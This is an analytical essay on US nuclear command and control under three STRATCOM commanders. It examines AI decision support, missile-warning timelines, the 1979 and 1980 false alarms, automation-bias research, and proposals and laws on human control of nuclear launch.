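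Richard appears to have said nothing about human control of AI. The subject does not come up in his written testimony of 2021 and 2022, the August 2022 speech, or his interviews with the Mitchell Institute, the Defense Writers Group, Brookings and Hudson. The closest he came was a promise in March 2022 to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and to keep its use "safe, secure, reliable, and consistent with our values". He did tell Brookings that all US weapons are under "positive control" and do exactly what the president says, but he was describing the locks and procedures that prevent an accidental launch, and AI had not come up.

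### Shared networks and entanglement

A network that draws on any sensor will mix nuclear and conventional systems. In July 2020 a reporter asked Richard how NC3 would fit with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. He expected "a high degree of integration", but "not 100 percent". The nuclear mission needed some equipment of its own, he said, because failure would be so serious, just as the Navy keeps 14 submarines for nuclear deterrence alone. He favored sharing the rest because bombers and submarines are part of the wider force and commanders need to coordinate them with conventional operations, and because building everything twice would waste money.

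The main objection is entanglement, which James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). US early-warning satellites also help defend against conventional missiles, so an enemy in a conventional war would have good reason to attack them. Washington might mistake that attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

David Ensor, chairing an interview with Richard in January 2021, raised a different version of this worry. He asked whether shared systems might leave an adversary unsure what it was facing and under pressure to react. Richard replied that no country had ever kept its nuclear and conventional command and control completely separate. He said the first emergency message of the nuclear age was a telegram from President Truman over ordinary channels, and he saw "no move to do anything differently".

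This is fair as history, but it doesn't show that sharing is safe. Truman's telegram went out when no other country had nuclear weapons. Today Russia and China can attack satellites and computer networks far from any battlefield, as Richard kept warning. He recognised part of the problem, saying that the United States had to protect its command and control "while not incentivizing the opponent to do something you don't want him to do". He promised that the country would be as thoughtful about this as it had always been, but gave no specific safeguard.

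More sharing would also weaken Richard's argument that NC3 is safe from hackers partly because it is isolated, since every new connection to a conventional network reduces that isolation. Keeping a separate core for the most important functions, as he suggested in 2020, would address this problem if the core included missile warning. But warning is also where he most wanted to combine data from every available sensor.

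### Cotton, Correll and the programme in 2026

Air Force General Anthony Cotton, who succeeded Richard in December 2022, was much more explicit about AI. In October 2024 he said that AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage", meaning they help one side decide better and sooner than its opponent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) reports that he also stressed the need for "a human decision in the loop".

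Some people took Cotton to mean that AI should make nuclear decisions. He rejected this the following month, in a conversation published as CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). He said STRATCOM had nothing like the computer that nearly starts a war in the film *WarGames*, and never would. He wanted AI to sort intelligence, track the state of his forces and help his planners. If a president asked for something new, Cotton wanted to return with options in "a couple of minutes" rather than a couple of hours.

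By Blair's estimate, drawing up a new plan takes far too long for a president facing an incoming attack. If planning took two minutes, a president with 9.5 minutes could ask for a plan better suited to the attack. But Cotton was describing a capability he would like to have, and he cited no trial in which STRATCOM had planned that quickly.

Cotton also tried to bring order to NC3 modernisation. He said about 110 people across the government thought they had a vote on it, so he called a summit in Omaha and told anyone who could not make decisions to stay away. The resulting roadmap had three phases, covering what the forces needed immediately, within five years, and later. Part of the purpose was to match the Pentagon's five-year budget plans, so that each service knew what it had to pay for and when.

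Admiral Richard Correll, a submariner like Richard and previously deputy commander, succeeded Cotton in December 2025 (Evans, 2025, *NSRI Executive Director Statement Regarding USSTRATCOM Change of Command*). At his confirmation hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025), one senator said the next commander would have to continue Cotton's roadmap. In his written answers to the committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, Correll promised to champion modern NC3 and said STRATCOM was helping to set the requirements for attack warning in Golden Dome.

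Correll has maintained Cotton's position on AI. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions but would help them decide better, and that it could flag signs of change long before a human analyst noticed them. Richard similarly hoped in 2022 to understand an opponent earlier.

At STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in 2026, Correll said the Pentagon was modernising NC3 while replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers and bringing in AI and autonomous systems. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* quotes him as calling this a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort. He has also said that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology, in part because intelligence data often stays inside individual agencies and commands. Richard told the Senate in April 2021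 that STRATCOM was trying to break down such barriers.

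## Whether faster information makes a nuclear decision safer

Richard's main answer to shorter warning times was to get information to leaders faster, so that they would keep their decision space. A president could use the minutes saved to deliberate or to launch sooner.

The critics discussed here dispute this general reasoning and do not single out Richard. On AI, *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) both quote his successor as STRATCOM commander, Cotton, rather than Richard. Peter Hays is a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, and Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

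### Time to think or time to act

An early alarm makes a nuclear decision safer if the president waits for radar to check it, but more dangerous if the president acts before then. Suppose a land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers accept the satellite report without waiting for radar, which would report at about minute 10. The president can start choosing 3.5 minutes after launch and must send the order by minute 23. A president who decides in the first six minutes of that window acts before radar can contradict the satellites, and so knows less than one who had to wait. A president who waits until officers have assessed the radar report still has about ten minutes left.

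Commanders in conventional wars have tended to use the time they save to act sooner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, in the 2026 war against Iran. Information that once took hours or days reached senior commanders in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) warns of what can happen when forces rely on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Her example, from the same war, is the strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 150 people.

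Hays writes that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would allow longer conferences among more decision makers. Even so, his first recommendation is to put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed, because faster systems might bypass the sensors that corroborate a first report. Shanahan judges that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. His view is not far from Hays's, because the benefit Hays describes comes from better evidence rather than from the faster decisions that worry Shanahan.

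A rule could help keep the saved minutes for deliberation. For example, STRATCOM could decline to recommend a launch until it had data from a second, independent sensor. This rule would work against an ordinary land-based missile but would be much harder to follow against a glider, because radar would detect the glider so late.

### Does the president have to decide before impact?

William Perry, defence secretary under President Clinton, and Tom Collina, then at the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supports nuclear disarmament, want to remove the deadline for a launch decision. In *The Button* (2020) they argue that the United States is more likely to blunder into nuclear war through a false alarm than to suffer a surprise attack. They would rule out launching on warning and retire the land-based missiles, so that a president could wait to see whether anything exploded before replying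 from submarines. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, also wanted to end reliance on launching on warning.

Richard's own testimony supports much of this. In April 2021 he told senators that submarines provide "an assured response capability in any scenario" and give the president "significant latitude for response options". If that is right, losing the silos would be a disaster but would not disarm the United States.

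Defenders of prompt launch reply that the option matters even if no president ever uses it. An attacker who knew that the United States would always wait could count on finding the missiles in their silos. One who thinks they may already have gone has to consider that hundreds of warheads would be wasted on empty holes. Hays describes American policy in these terms. Washington deliberately does not say whether it would launch on confirmed warning, after the first detonations or after the whole attack, so that no enemy can plan around the answer. (He reserves "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations, a narrower meaning than most writers give it.)

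Richard called the land-based missiles "the most responsive leg" of the nuclear force, able to strike targets that appear suddenly. He added that their dispersal gives an enemy "an intractable targeting problem", and that without them China would become a nuclear peer. But dispersal would help even if the president never launched on warning, since an attacker would still have to aim at some 400 silos. The comparison with China concerns the size and make-up of the two forces, and only the point about responsiveness depends on speed. Most of these reasons for keeping the missiles therefore don't support launching them on warning.

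The submarines might also become easier to find. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submerged submarines reliably would undermine confidence in retaliation and make a first strike more tempting. Waiting would then be much riskier. For now, Richard's description of the submarines as "virtually undetected" still supports Perry and Collina's case for waiting.

Retiring the land-based missiles would remove the deadline, but Congress has made that harder. According to *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 wrote the minimum of 400 land-based missiles into the permanent US Code. The federation calls the number arbitrary. The requirement does not specify when a president should fire the missiles.

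### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command headquarters and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into NORAD's live warning computers, and the screens agreed because they all drew on it. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, contacted the warning sites directly and learned that the satellites and radars had detected no missiles.

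It took about six minutes to establish that there was no attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard. The officers never escalated the alarm to a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president. NORAD later built a separate facility so engineers could test software away from the live system.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a different cause, a failed 46-cent chip in the equipment that passed NORAD's messages to other command posts. The chip was inserting false numbers where the count of missiles should have been zero. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. The numbers kept changing, and the Pentagon's screens did not match. When the command telephoned NORAD, officers there said their sensors showed nothing. News reports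 at the time said the check took about three minutes. Meanwhile, bomber crews had started their engines, and the Pacific command's flying command post had taken off. NORAD left the equipment running to trace the fault, which produced another false alarm on 6 June.

Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, got a call in the night about one such alarm. The officer who called had already concluded that it was false and wanted help finding out what had gone wrong.

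Six minutes is twice the time warning crews now have for their preliminary judgement. In the earlier time budget, the extra three minutes would cut the president's time from 9.5 minutes to 6.5 for a land-based missile. For a submarine missile fired from close range, they would use up all 2.5 minutes available. Faster checking would therefore help, and AI might provide it. Agahi suggests software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot unusual readings from a faulty sensor. She also describes a Northrop Grumman program, under development in 2024, that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. In both years, software that compared the screens with the raw sensor data might have found the discrepancy in seconds.

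Delivering the same false data faster would only have started the bombers' engines sooner. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows what a second report is worth:

odds of attack after the report = odds before × P(report | attack) / P(report | no attack)

Suppose, for illustration, that radar always detects a real attack and wrongly confirms one false satellite alarm in 1,000. A matching radar report then multiplies the odds of a real attack by 1,000. But if both reports pass through a computer running a test scenario, radar will appear to confirm the attack every time, so its report doesn't change the odds. The 1979 screens failed in this way.

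The network Richard wanted, which would correlate data from any sensor, could strengthen or weaken this check. More sensors give officers more chances to catch a mistake, as long as they can still see each sensor's raw data without going through the shared software. If they cannot, Shanahan's worry about cascading errors applies. A small mistake in one AI model could pass into others that use its output, and several assessments might then agree because they share the same error.

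### Automation bias

People also have to be willing to doubt what the software shows. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, can lead people to miss a danger because no alarm sounded or to act on a false alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. People could therefore find it harder to question a warning aid that had been right for years.

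Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers handle such advice. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take an online survey, and 236 completed it. Each cadet identified a target in a hypothetical military task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education and had done the same experiment. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability.

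This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training was the cause, because the cadets may have differed from the public before they began training. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for it. Duty officers facing a possible nuclear attack would have far more reason to take care, but they would also be under far more stress.

Medical research gives some idea of what time pressure does. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, researchers used a measure called weight of advice, usually calculated as

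weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first answers 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 scores 0.75. The average score rose under time pressure, meaning that participants moved further towards the software's answer, and wrong advice seemed to do more harm. But AI advice also appeared to offset some of the decline in performance that time pressure caused when people worked alone. Automation bias was not the main bias the researchers found.

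The wider evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the results that found the bias came from paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their real jobs found weaker evidence or none. A trained warning crew is probably more like the experts than the online workers, though none of these experiments reproduced a nuclear alarm.

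People can also make the opposite mistake and reject software that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Hays treats it as a warning about automated acceleration. Kahn and colleagues point out that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Their reading fits the US Navy's inquiry better, since the ship's data correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The crew got accurate information quickly but had too little time to sort it out, which is evidence against the idea that faster data alone makes decisions safer.

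In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the strategist Peter W. Singer doubts that political leaders would blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. He is probably right about an explicit recommendation to launch. Leaders would find it harder to resist a bias that enters earlier, when software filters the signals that reach the officers who brief the president, because the president may not know that AI contributed to the briefing. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) called this influence on what commanders believe one of the most consequential risks.

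### When rivals speed up too

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that faster, more autonomous weapons can make crises less stable even if every system works as intended. A country that fears losing quickly has more reason to strike first, and each side may automate more to keep up with the other.

Whether speed makes a nuclear decision safer depends on what each side speeds up. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that researchers disagree about whether AI and autonomous systems are destabilising. Some fear escalation too fast for people to control, while others, including Horowitz in earlier work, see possible benefits, such as earlier and more accurate warning that could give leaders time to consider a response. One country can improve its warning without threatening another, but shortening the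 interval between warning and launch does threaten a rival, which then has less time to correct a mistake before missiles are launched.

Richard saw this danger in China's apparent move towards launch on warning. In his April 2021 testimony, he added that new networks would let Chinese decisions skip levels of command, and warned that "compressed timelines" raised "the potential for error and miscalculation".

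Experience helped American crews doubt what their screens showed in 1979 and 1980, but the United States keeps the same launch option that Richard found unsettling for China to have. Beijing could also use his reasoning to justify its change, arguing that it needs to detect American weapons sooner and respond faster because they might destroy its missiles with little warning.

A mistake by either country could lead the other to make one. A Chinese officer who saw American command aircraft take off during a false alarm would have to guess why, perhaps with Chinese missiles already on high alert. Faster American assessment would reduce this risk if it let commanders cancel the alarm before the aircraft took off, but would increase it if it led them to launch the aircraft on weaker evidence.

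Richard's concerns about China also went beyond decision time. Defense One's *US Nuclear Fears Are Shifting From a Clear Russian Threat* (2021) quotes him as telling senators that China could use its nuclear forces coercively in a way that would "limit our decision space in crisis". That kind of pressure leaves a president with too few acceptable options, and faster sensors would do little to add more.

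### Automated response and human control

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who worked in US military education and research, took the argument about shrinking decision time much further. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they argued that faster and stealthier weapons could leave a president unable to respond before an attack arrived. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance. The proposal appeared three months before Richard took command of STRATCOM, and he did not call for anything like it.

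Their title refers to a Soviet system, also known as Perimeter, that was less automatic than its nickname suggests. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once the Soviet leadership switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch passed to an officer in a protected bunker. False data on a warning screen would not have met these conditions. A system that responded to warning alone could have treated the test scenario of November 1979 as a real attack.

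A government might also automate its nuclear launch to frighten rivals, even if it had plenty of time to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening any country that helped it. They randomly varied the threat. Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones, and there was some inconsistent evidence that automating the launch made a threat even more credible or effective. The public also thought that automation made accidental use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not.

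AI decision support leaves the choice with people. In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, the former State Department official Christopher Ford argues that such support could help a president with only a few minutes to compare tailored responses and the harm each would do to civilians. Ford is comparing this with the hurried choice a president would face today, and he accepts that human advisers with hours or days might do better. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that menus of options generated by algorithms may leave out creative alternatives. Every such menu should include the option to wait.

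American law deals mainly with the order to launch. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, summarises a policy that Congress enacted in December 2024. Under the policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. A fully automatic response would conflict with it, but "should not" is weaker than a ban.

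In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, as part of its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would not ban AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the bill, while the Senate text was the committee's version. Also in June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

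The enacted policy and the proposed ban are both obstacles to the system Lowther and McGiffin wanted. Neither sets a minimum time for deliberation or requires a second sensor to confirm an attack, so a president could obey both and still personally order a launch because of a false alarm.
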